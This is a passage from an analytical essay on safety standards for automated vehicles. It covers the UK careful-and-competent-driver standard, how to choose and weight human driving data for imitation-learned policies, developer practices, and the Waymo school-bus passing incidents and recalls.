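The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, consulted on three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. The second focuses on blame, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does, and the third is close to the view that safety means fewer crashes. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use.

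The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the first. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at a level of safety equal to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles. In *Automated vehicles*, the government proposed ten:

1. Obey traffic law and the Highway Code.
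2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively.
4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably and signal intentions clearly.
6. Improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group.
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services.
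9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the vehicle's design.
10. Take account of the place where the vehicle will operate.

A driving instructor would recognise most of this. When the government asked people what careful and competent driving meant, most described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and driving smoothly. The government grouped their answers into five themes: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. The ninth and tenth principles cover concerns specific to automated vehicles, and the tenth also sets a condition on using data from human drivers.

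The government reasons that if automated vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers, and the roads will become safer. That is plausible, but as with the driving test, the behaviour assessed may not predict risk well. The National Academies study found that the skills exam had limited value in predicting which teenagers would be high-risk drivers, although more points for poor lane control and speed at junctions were associated with a 29% higher likelihood of being in the high-risk group. An assessment of automated vehicles could give more weight to the behaviour that best predicts harm, once enough data exist to identify it.

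The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade association techUK, explains that officials will analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. The principles were still a draft in late November, when MPs debated driverless vehicles. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that vehicles in use would be monitored on a continuing basis. The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. A poor repair could leave a car's sensors misaligned, and the car might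 then fail an examination it had previously passed.

#### Examiners for automated vehicles

DVSA has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle designs, to apply the driving examiners' framework to automated vehicles, producing a set of behavioural competencies. Officials will first use these to assess applications for commercial pilot schemes, and the government expects them to help later with full authorisation.

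The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more demanding reference point for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane. The reference point is a careful and competent driver, defined as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners at CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. Assessors would compare the system's behaviour with several categories taken from human driving standards. Such a driver is much more skilled than a new driver who barely passed the test, and the authorities can identify and observe people who meet this definition.

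Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the US regulator, NHTSA, also intends to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards so that manufacturers can know with certainty whether a vehicle complies.

#### The UN regulations

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also accommodates countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The draft that the British government quoted called for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

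A driving examiner assesses only the driver, but the UN rules for automated vehicles also cover the manufacturer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main requirements. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life, and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. They must also monitor and report on performance after vehicles enter service. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. These requirements partly make up for the limits of a single examination, because they give regulators a chance to discover when a vehicle that passed is driving badly.

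### What road users expect of one another

On 13 September 1899, Henry Bliss was helping his companion down from a streetcar in New York when a car hit him. He became the first person in the United States to die in a car crash. The driver was passing unusually close to the streetcar because of a parked truck. He had broken no traffic law, since the city had no traffic code until 1903, and a court acquitted him of manslaughter. But he could perhaps have expected passengers to step down, and slowed before entering the gap.

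Fraade-Blanar and colleagues use this case to introduce Drivership, their term for good driving behaviour. Four of the seven main authors work for Waymo. They argue that good driving means meeting the expectations that road users reasonably have of one another, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Empirical expectations are beliefs about what people will do, based on experience. Many drivers will speed.
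- Normative expectations are beliefs about what people ought to do. Drivers ought to keep to a safe speed.
- Furtherance expectations are beliefs about what people could do to improve the road system.

After a minor freeway collision, a driver may expect from experience that the other driver will flee, although both ought to pull over onto the shoulder. If their cars can move, leaving at the next exit could be better still, because stopping on the shoulder may lead to a second crash. If enough people came to accept this, it would become something drivers ought to do.

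Drivership consists mainly of what drivers ought to do, as far as it is feasible. For example, the average car takes 132 feet to stop from 60 mph, and the record is 86 feet, so people cannot reasonably expect a car to stop in 75 feet, but they can expect it to stop in less than 175. Drivership also includes courtesy where nobody is at risk of injury, but an unsafe manoeuvre is not good driving, even if it is courteous.

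The careful and competent driver is not the average driver, partly because what people do differs from what they ought to do. This difference also puts the UK draft's first principle, which requires obedience to the law, in tension with its fifth, which requires predictable behaviour. Where most people drive at 38 mph in a 30 mph zone, a car that keeps to the limit obeys the law but may surprise the driver behind. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues would generally favour what drivers ought to do, while recognising that a manoeuvre that surprises others can start a conflict.

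They also use Drivership to assess risk. They would consider the remaining risk reasonable if someone else creates a danger and the automated car responds properly, even if a severe collision follows. This matches how people judge human drivers, but it gives great influence to whoever defines a proper response. Expectations differ between regions and are sometimes unsettled. In one survey, 19% of people considered hands-free phone calls at the wheel dangerous, yet 42% supported a ban. The researchers want public discussion to establish shared expectations, which would be more credible than a company choosing the norms for its own cars.

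### The objection that the standard is vague

Participants in the British government's workshops often found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, and a public call for evidence did not produce a clear definition. Researchers have not agreed on one either. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a description that lists ten qualities of such a driver, including patience, anticipation and caution, while other studies recommend courtesy, empathy or assertiveness. A list of qualities is not enough for a planner that must decide whether to pull out into traffic, because it doesn't specify how much patience is too much.

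Some wording in the UK draft may weaken the standard. Clinch and Chamberlayne, giving a law firm's views in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous Vehicles Statement Of Safety Principles Consultation*, object that being "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard itself. They also want vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, whereas the draft says only that they should seek to minimise it. techUK supports the standard but wants further guidance, and asks regulators to judge behaviour proportionately and in context.

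The driving test's phrase "safe and reasonable progress" is no more precise than the UK principles, but DVSA supplements it with examples of faults at each grade. It also trains examiners to apply these examples and supervises their marking to keep it uniform. DVSA accepts that its guide cannot describe every situation. Regulators could build a similar collection of graded examples for automated vehicles, which would probably help more than a longer definition.

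Developers would still need to choose numbers before an examiner sees the car. A planner has to compute a path with a definite gap to a cyclist, whereas a person can learn to leave "plenty of room". Formal rules supply these numbers, as do reference driver models, which calculate how a good human driver would respond to a conflict. The careful and competent standard can't replace either, but it is useful for deciding whether the chosen numbers lead to sensible driving and for recognising when a car should depart from them.

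### The objection that the standard is too low

When an earlier British government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics consider it unambitious for machines that do not get tired or drunk and can detect hazards sooner than people. The consultancy DG Cities found that raising the standard above a careful and competent human driver could significantly increase public support for automated vehicles.

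The government replies that the standard is already higher than average driving. It also could not find a definition of a higher standard, because many people who described better driving named the same behaviours as for careful and competent driving. A higher British standard would also add to the international requirements, which could delay approval and therefore any reduction in injuries. One respondent warned that very cautious automated cars might provoke aggressive driving by other drivers.

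The lack of a definition is a good reason to be careful about naming a higher standard, but it is not evidence that the present standard is high enough. Waymo's low crash rates cannot show whether it is, because there is no known crash rate for careful and competent drivers to compare them with.

A standard of equal safety could also let developers use a machine's advantages for something other than safety, such as speed. In the earlier example, a person who responds in one second can drive at 31 mph and still stop within 30 metres. A car that responds in half a second can stop within the same distance from 36 mph, or within 23 metres from 31 mph. Both speeds meet the rule about stopping within the visible distance, but only at the lower speed does the car use its faster response to widen the safety margin. Speed limits would sometimes rule out the higher speed, though not on a winding country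 road where the limit is 60 mph.

The UK draft provides some protection because it treats the standard as a minimum and separately requires safer roads overall. Regulators could go further by judging care against what the vehicle can do. A driver who has good mirrors but does not use them is careless. An automated car is careless in the same way if it detects a cyclist in the dark well before a person could, but does not slow down until a person would have.

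## The view that safe driving is best taught by selected examples

An examiner can recognise a good drive without a complete definition of one. If most experienced drivers can do the same, developers could collect recordings of good driving and train a policy to copy them, without having to spell out everything that makes the driving good.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) made an early version of this case in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both could drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently write a reward function for "driving well". It would have to weigh following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, position on the road and the number of lane changes against one another. They noted that showing a young adult how to drive is much easier than writing such a function.

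They also showed that a policy can do nearly as well as an expert by the expert's own priorities, even if nobody ever states them. Suppose the quality of driving is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as collisions and time spent in the middle lane. Let μ be the list of a driver's average totals for each feature, and w the list of weights, scaled so that their sizes add up to at most 1. If the policy's list, μ(π), is within a distance ε of the expert's, μ(E), then

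|w·μ(π) − w·μ(E)| ≤ ε.

This holds for every possible w, so the designer doesn't need to know the weights, but someone still has to list the features. If the list omits the distance to cyclists, a policy can match the expert on every listed feature and still pass cyclists too closely.

Newer driving policies learn directly from camera images, without such a list. The blog qwagrox reproduces a post by Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla vice-president, who argues that human values are easier to learn from data than to codify. In one of his examples, a car must either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter the oncoming lane, which is usually dangerous, but here the lane is visibly empty. Teslarati quotes him calling such choices "mini-trolley problems". A programmer would have to write separate exceptions to the lane rule for puddles, double-parked vans and fallen branches, whereas recordings can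 include all three situations.

Recordings of human driving also show people speeding, tailgating and rolling through stop signs. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* that plain imitation favours what is common and incorrect over what is rare and correct. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so a policy that copies them will do the same. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz run Mobileye, which sells a rival approach built partly on formal rules. But Vanhoucke, a researcher at Waymo, which relies heavily on learned driving, makes a similar criticism in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, warning that copying experts optimises an incomplete objective and can lead to safety hazards. The case for teaching by example therefore depends on choosing the examples well.

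### From recordings to a training set

Developers first have to choose whose driving to record. They can employ trained drivers or collect recordings from customers' cars. Customers cover far more miles and meet more rare events, but nobody has checked how well they drive. Developers also need to judge individual stretches of driving as well as drivers, because good drivers have careless moments and poor drivers handle many situations well.

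The next step is to cut the recordings into segments. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 20-second clips from a public NVIDIA collection of about 300,000. The length of a segment affects how fairly anyone can judge it. A segment that is too short may show a driver braking hard but not the ball that rolled into the road beforehand, while one lapse in a segment that is too long can disqualify several minutes of good driving.

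Software then flags segments that may contain bad driving. Every kind of flag makes mistakes in both directions:

| Flag | Good driving it may flag | Bad driving it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A stationary car that someone hits from behind | Overtaking on a blind bend when nothing is coming |
| Short time-to-collision | A careful driver whom another car cuts in front of | Tailgating at a steady speed |
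| Hard braking | An emergency stop for a child | Failing to brake when someone steps out |
| Broken traffic rule | Crossing a solid line to avoid a fallen branch | Driving at the speed limit in thick fog |

Time-to-collision is a common test for a conflict, an encounter that will end in a collision unless someone changes speed or direction. It is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and course. For one car following another, with a gap d between them,

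time-to-collision = d / (vᵣ − v_f),

where vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front one. A car doing 15 m/s that is 20 metres behind a car doing 10 m/s has a time-to-collision of four seconds. If the developer flags anything below 1.5 seconds, the software will flag this segment once the gap has shrunk to 7.5 metres.

When both cars travel at the same speed, the time-to-collision is infinite however close they are, so the formula gives no warning. Suppose they are 10 metres apart at 20 m/s and the leader starts to brake at 8 m/s². If the follower has not reacted, the time-to-collision is 2.25 seconds after half a second of braking and 0.75 seconds after a full second. To catch tailgating before anyone brakes, the developer can add a second test, the gap divided by the follower's speed, which is half a second here.

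Flags based on movement also cannot distinguish scenes that call for different conduct. Lim and colleagues sorted clips into 240 categories by how the car accelerated, how it turned and what kinds of road user were nearby, but a detour round roadworks, a school bus unloading and an ambulance ahead could all fall into the same category. The team therefore had a vision-language model fill in 27 fields for each of 5,258 clips, such as whether another vehicle cut in and whether a pedestrian was near the car's path.

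People review the doubtful cases. Lim's team looked at sheets of still frames with the model's tags underneath. To judge conduct, a reviewer would need to see enough of the clip to tell, for instance, whether a driver braked hard because a hazard appeared suddenly or because the driver looked at the road too late.

The developer can then do one of four things with a bad segment. The simplest is to remove it. Reducing its weight keeps a rare scene in the training data but limits the influence of the driver's conduct. Labelling it as poor lets the policy learn to tell good driving from bad, so that the developer can later request good driving. The developer can also keep the situation but replace the driver's action with a better one, such as a full stop where the driver rolled through.

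Lim and colleagues selected data mainly for coverage. Over four rounds they picked 1,400 clips from a pool of 9,924, looking for situations that their existing data lacked or that resembled their model's failures. They kept every clip in the pool that showed an accident or breakdown. They removed clips in which the recording car left the marked drivable area, but they took this as a sign of unreliable labels, not bad driving. A curated dataset can therefore cover many situations without anyone having checked how well people drove in them.

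### How weights change what a policy learns

The effect of these choices is easiest to see in the formula that training minimises. Let the policy π assign a probability to each possible action a in each situation s. The weighted loss is

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

The inner sum covers each moment t in segment i, and wᵢ is the weight of that segment. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to what the driver did. A segment with a weight of 2 counts twice, and one with a weight of 0 has no effect. Filtering means setting every weight to 0 or 1.

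In an illustrative case, a developer has recordings of 1,000 approaches to a stop sign. Drivers stop fully in 50 of them and roll through in the other 950. Let p be the probability that the policy stops fully, and give each full stop a weight w and each rolling stop a weight of 1. The loss is

L = −50w log p − 950 log(1 − p),

which is smallest when

p = 50w / (50w + 950).

With plain copying, w is 1 and p is 5%. To make the policy stop 95% of the time, w must be 361, the solution to 0.95 = 50w / (50w + 950). Filtering out every rolling stop would raise p to 100%.

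The result also depends on how the policy turns probabilities into driving. If it always takes the most probable action, plain copying produces no full stops, and any weight above 19 makes it come to a full stop every time. A policy trained to minimise squared error predicts an average. If the rolling drivers passed the line at 5 mph, it would still roll past at about 4.75 mph.

A weight of 361 makes the policy depend heavily on a few drivers. These 1,000 recordings carry about as much information as 55 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula for weighted samples (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights). If two of the 50 drivers stopped halfway over the line, the policy would also learn to do that.

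Heavy weighting can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose one in 1,000 pedestrians waiting at the kerb steps out without warning. If the developer gives those recordings a weight of 111, one in ten will step out in the weighted data, and the policy may brake for people who are only waiting. Major (2025), who runs the driverless-car company Motional, gives a similar warning from her experience there in *Why an Exceptional Coach is Needed for Autonomous Vehicles*. She writes that too many difficult situations in the training data produce an overly conservative policy, while the wrong training can produce one that drives smoothly and assertively but without enough caution.

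### Stopping for the traffic instead of the sign

The stop-sign calculation assumes that the 50 drivers stopped because of the sign. Suppose instead that most of them stopped because traffic was coming, and that the policy can see the traffic:

| Situation | Full stops | Rolling stops | Policy stops, all weights 1 | Policy stops, full stops weighted 361 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic coming | 48 | 12 | 80% | 99.9% |
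| Junction clear | 2 | 938 | 0.2% | 43.5% |

The policy now stops almost every time there is traffic, but less than half the time when the junction is clear. On the same mix of approaches, it would stop fully about 47% of the time, not 95%. The weighting made traffic much more common in training than on the road, so the policy scores well in training by stopping for traffic. To reach 95% at clear junctions, the developer would have to give each of the two full stops there a weight of 8,911.

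Filtering doesn't solve this problem either. The policy also trains on recordings of junctions without stop signs, where drivers stop for crossing traffic and otherwise drive on. The rule "stop if something is coming" fits all of those recordings and 48 of the 50 that remain after filtering. A network could learn that rule and treat the other two as exceptions.

Researchers can test what a policy has learned by changing the scene. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) describes such tests on ChauffeurNet, an experimental policy trained on the equivalent of about 60 days of expert driving. In simulation, ChauffeurNet came to a full stop at a stop sign. When the researchers deleted the sign and replayed the scene, it no longer did, so it had been responding to the sign. In another scene, they deleted a queue of stopped vehicles, and ChauffeurNet drove on.

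To find out whether the policy in the table stops for the sign or for the traffic, the developer would need to keep the sign and remove the traffic. A reviewer who grades only whether the car stopped would miss this difference. If the car rolls through once the traffic is gone, the remedy is to add more recordings of full stops at clear junctions or replace the rolling stops with full ones. Waymo's post concludes that a large number of demonstrations is not enough, and that knowing what expert drivers were reacting to is critical.

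### What developers say they do

#### Aurora

The truck company Aurora combines examples with written constraints in its system for proposing and ranking trajectories. Bagnell explains that the system proposes only trajectories the truck could physically drive. The ranking then enforces more complex requirements, such as that the truck must not avoid one expected collision by causing another.

Aurora learns most of the ranking from recordings of expert drivers, meaning people who are well trained, focused and attentive. Training looks for a reward function R that makes the trajectories those drivers chose as probable as possible. In the maximum entropy model, which Bagnell names as the basis of the method, the probability of a trajectory τ is

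P(τ) = exp R(τ) / Σ exp R(τ′),

where the sum covers all the proposals. Suppose a truck approaches a car that has stopped on the shoulder. The reward is 3 for moving over a lane, 2 for slowing down in the same lane and 0 for carrying on unchanged. The probabilities are then about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. If recordings show experts moving over more often than that, training raises the reward for moving over.

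On the road, the truck follows the trajectory with the highest reward. This removes occasional lapses, because a mistake that experts make 10% of the time never ranks first. But if most experts follow too closely in a certain kind of traffic, the truck will do so every time. The choice of experts therefore matters a great deal, but Bagnell does not explain how Aurora checks that a driver was attentive.

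Examples are weakest in very rare situations, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down an interstate or running a red light. Expert drivers may never have faced one and may respond badly if they do. Aurora writes fixed constraints for these cases, which it calls invariants. Mobileye's *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* offers one reason more data may not be enough. If a situation makes up one in 100,000 examples, a million training steps with one example each will include it about ten times. The other steps keep adjusting the same network, and random variation in what drivers do adds noise to those adjustments even when the policy already handles common situations well.

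Where demonstrations are missing or uninformative, the people who label Aurora's virtual tests can mark one trajectory as better than another, and training adjusts the reward to match their preference. A reviewer does not need to have driven in such a situation or to score either trajectory. Developers of language models use the same technique, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

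#### Waymo, Tesla, Wayve and Nvidia

Waymo once relied heavily on high-quality manual driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual data. A separate AI model called the Critic reviews the driverless mileage and flags anything that could have been better. According to Waymo, its checks include safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness through turns and comfortable braking. The company then generates improved versions of the flagged behaviour and trains on those, so it mainly replaces bad examples. It tests the retrained policy in simulation, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.

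Waymo says that without a good Critic, its driving policy would risk evaluating its own performance. However, the Critic, the simulator and the policy all derive from the same model. If that model fails to detect some kind of danger, all three might miss it. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities and expert human judgement, which could catch mistakes that the models share.

Tesla has published little about its criteria, and the most specific account comes from a biography of Elon Musk quoted by Greenspun (2023). By early 2023, the company had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. A Tesla engineer said it used human driving only where people "handled a situation well". Labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". This gives graders a familiar standard, but passengers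 award the stars and may not notice when a driver forces a cyclist to brake.

Job adverts give some idea of how the British company Wayve selects its data. Its *Engineering Manager* advert describes a data curation team responsible for filtering, quality checks and the overall mix of video. Another advert is for a scientist who can identify valuable data from the model's errors and uncertainty, the data's rarity, or how well the data matches specific driving behaviours, though neither advert names those behaviours. TechIntelPro's *Wayve Acquires Quality Match to Boost AI Driving Data Quality & Safety* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Wayve bought a German data-quality company to help it produce training data that others can audit.

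NVIDIA sells tools for selecting training examples. *Autonomous Vehicle Model Development* advertises "safety-grade data curation" that provides the right data, not just more of it. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using the company's Alpamayo 2 Super model to find interesting scenarios and label them with plausible trajectories and reasons. A developer who trained on those labels would also adopt the model's standard of sensible driving, including any mistakes in it.

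These documents show that selection is common, but few state what makes a segment good enough to keep. An outsider could not use them to predict whether a given rolling stop would end up in the training data.

### The UK draft clause on human data

A regulator could set some conditions on the human driving that developers use. The tenth of the UK's draft safety principles, in *Automated vehicles*, comes close to this. Under this principle, when officials consider whether a vehicle travels safely by comparing it with human drivers or using data from them, the data should represent comparable places and circumstances and be "sufficiently representative of GB drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules".

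Suppose a developer claims that its car leaves as much room for cyclists as human drivers do, and supports this with recordings from wide suburban roads in Arizona. Under the draft, officials could object that British lanes are narrower. They could also object if the recordings came from Leeds but included drivers looking at their phones.

The clause is about evidence of safety, so as drafted it would not forbid a developer to train on unfiltered recordings, provided the finished vehicle could be shown to be safe in other ways. It would still give developers a reason to record where each example came from and what the driver was doing, since they may want to use the same data for training and as evidence of safety.

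To apply the clause, the developer would need a camera in the cabin or drivers whose condition somebody had checked, because a camera facing the road cannot show whether the driver was drunk or reading a message. The three conditions, that a driver be sober, attentive and law-abiding, also leave out skill. A new driver who meets them all may still be slow to notice a child between parked cars. To represent careful and competent drivers, a dataset would have to be selected for anticipation as well.

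### The objection that a filter is a specification

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that learning from data only moves the hand-written code offline, from the car to the process that prepares its training data, although supporters often say it avoids hand-written rules. For example, someone has to choose the threshold when a developer deletes every segment with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds, and someone has to tell graders what to look for when they choose videos.

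The objection is correct, and mistakes in a filter can have serious effects. Kieto kept a simulated recording only if the car had made one of the manoeuvres available at the next junction and more examples of that manoeuvre were still needed. The simulator's autopilot was ignoring traffic lights and signs, but the check did not cover them, so no recording was rejected for this reason. Lim and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their planner's labels, which omit the state of traffic lights, so the planner can drive through a red one.

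A filter can also have the same fault as "avoid collisions", because footage of a parked car would pass every test for crashes, conflicts and hard braking. Even without such footage, the filter would favour timid drivers. Suppose 10% of segments come from people who hesitate at every junction. If the filter removes 5% of their segments and 40% of everyone else's, their share of the training data rises to 15%. The developer would need another test for needless delay, like the one the driving examiners use.

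Still, filtering recordings is easier than controlling a car with a rule, because a filter can take as long as necessary and use what happened afterwards. A planner approaching a parked van has to decide at once whether to slow down for a child who may not be there, while a reviewer can watch the approach again, notice feet under the van and see whether the driver had slowed in time. The developer can send a doubtful segment to a second reviewer, or discard it with little loss if there are many others like it.

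A filter also doesn't need to describe everything about good driving. It can remove examples of tailgating, and the vehicle can learn from the remaining recordings how people make room for a bus pulling out. This leaves less of the specification unwritten than plain imitation does, but the vehicle can still learn behavior that nobody thought to write down. That helps when the recorded drivers were considerate, but the danger is that they may have shared a bad habit that no flag detects.

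Developers would help outsiders by publishing their filters, as DVSA publishes its marking guide, along with examples of segments they keep and reject. Reviewers could then grade the same segments independently, and disagreements would show where the standard is unclear. At present a regulator can inspect a speed limit written into a planner much more easily than a grader's idea of a five-star driver.

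### The objection that near misses contain recoveries

A filter that removes every near miss also removes examples of drivers recovering from danger. If a driver drifts towards the kerb and steers back, the drift is a bad example but the correction is a good one. A policy trained without such corrections may fail to steer back when its own errors take it towards the kerb.

Developers met this problem early. The driver-assistance company comma.ai first trained a model to predict a human driver's steering from camera images, its founder recalls in *Imitation Learning* (geohot, 2023). On a highway, the model drove for perhaps ten seconds before its errors accumulated and it drifted to one side of the lane. Waymo's ChauffeurNet had similar trouble when it learned only by imitation. It got stuck behind a parked vehicle, and it could not recover after researchers pushed it off course on a bend.

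Waymo's researchers made artificial examples of recovering from driving errors, so that expert drivers would not have to mount kerbs on purpose to demonstrate it. They took a recorded trajectory, moved the car sideways in the middle of it, and fitted a smooth path back to the original end point. Some of the altered trajectories hit kerbs or other vehicles, so they added penalties for collisions to the training loss. The resulting policy steered round a parked vehicle and recovered on a bend.

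Hard braking raises the same difficulty. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 metres. If the developer has deleted every segment with braking harder than 4 m/s², every remaining stop from that speed takes at least 50 metres. Some policies could still produce harder braking, but the planner built by Lim and colleagues can choose only from 8,192 trajectories, which the team obtained by grouping recorded ones. The team used the same 4 m/s² threshold to sort hard braking into its own category rather than to delete it.

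One solution is to weight each moment separately instead of giving the whole segment one weight. For the drifting driver, the developer could set the weights to 0 while the car drifts and to 1 once the driver starts to steer back. The policy would then learn to steer away from the kerb without learning to drift towards it. A person or a program would have to find the moment when the driving became good. That moment is harder to find in traffic, where a driver who cuts in and then brakes to restore a gap may be making a second mistake.

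Recoveries can also be recorded while the policy is driving. Datagen's *Solving Autonomous Driving at Scale* describes operators who sit behind the wheel while a model drives and take over as soon as it makes a mistake. As in DAgger, each takeover shows a correction from a position that the model itself reached. But the operator should intervene early for safety, so these recordings will contain few corrections of large errors.

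Policies may sometimes recover without such examples. Kieto saw his policy leave the road, steer back and continue, although its training set contained no recordings made to teach recovery. But each recording started with the car up to 25 centimetres and 3° off its normal position, and Kieto suggests that the policy may have learned from the autopilot's small corrections how to correct larger errors. He did not measure how often the policy recovered, and it was alone on the road, so returning to the lane could not bring it into anyone's path.

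## Can driving be unsafe when nothing is hit?

Kieto's simulated car left the road and came back without harming anyone. A driving examiner would have failed it, but someone who judges driving only by the harm it does would not object. Cases like this are the first where the four answers to what safe driving requires differ.

### Specifying outcomes or behaviour

Textbooks on artificial intelligence advise designers to specify the outcome they want instead of the behaviour they think will produce it. In a classic example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for picking up dirt can raise its score by tipping the dirt out and collecting it again, which would gain it nothing if it earned points for a clean floor instead. Knox and colleagues apply this advice in criticising reward functions that give points for a style of driving.

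Regulators increasingly specify driving behaviour, as in Britain's driving test, the UK's draft safety principles and a California rule that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote. The California rule requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are designed to obey the state's Vehicle Code, except when breaking it is necessary to make people safer. Fraade-Blanar's team call behaviour a leading measure of safety and crashes a lagging one. Crashes and deaths also depend on things outside the driver's control, such as road layout and the distance to the nearest ambulance.

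The textbook advice and the regulations address partly different problems. A designer can simulate a situation a million times and count the results, but a regulator who learns that a car passed a stopped school bus has only that one event to judge from.

Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 stopped school buses without hitting a child. If safety is defined by outcomes, each pass is a little more evidence that the fleet can do this safely, though that conclusion would change if the fleet hit more children per bus encounter than human drivers do. If safety is defined by behaviour, the fleet has made 1,000 serious errors. Evidence of safety would then be cars stopping and staying stopped, both on the road and in tests that vary the bus, the street and the surrounding traffic.

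Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulation tests focus mostly on avoiding collisions and do not match what regulators require. They propose a framework that also assesses whether a vehicle drives carefully and competently, both in single scenarios and overall. Regulators could keep using it after a vehicle enters service.

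### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street and met a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then turned right to clear the front corner of the bus, crossed in front of it and drove along its far side. It passed the extended crossing arm, close to students getting off, and then the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought earlier similar incidents were likely.

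KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents of Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses by late November. In one of them, the district said, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to a district spokesman, the company refused.

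Waymo explained the fault in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car moved off.

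Both sides of the dispute can cite this explanation. "Do not hold up a bus" is an instruction about behaviour, and it went wrong in much the way the textbooks warn about. But counting crashes would not have revealed the fault, because there were none. Waymo's engineers found it while investigating a rise in the number of times its cars passed buses with their stop arms out.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over moving out of its way. In December it reviewed the problem again, including how often human drivers pass buses illegally, and recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 police citations to the fault, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, so the fault may not explain all of them.

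#### Incidents after the fix

Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes one that drove through an opposing lane on 19 December as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how human error contributed to a Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped on a wide, undivided street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Michigan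 answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it.

The Waymo had stopped as a careful driver would, but then a human assistant gave it false information. A stricter school bus rule would not have helped if the car relied on the assistant to tell it whether the rule applied. Copying the surrounding traffic would not have helped either, since five human drivers passed the same bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

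On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents had happened after the date Waymo reported the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

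The fix may still have helped, even though most incidents came after it. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, whereas almost a year had passed since. In Austin, the school district recorded about 1.5 incidents a week up to 20 November, then four in about nine weeks, which included the winter holiday. These figures suggest that the fix helped but was incomplete. NHTSA's count must include later incidents or other places, or use different criteria. Waymo's reply also has limits, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, and schools were closed for part of the period since March.

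#### The defence that nobody was hurt

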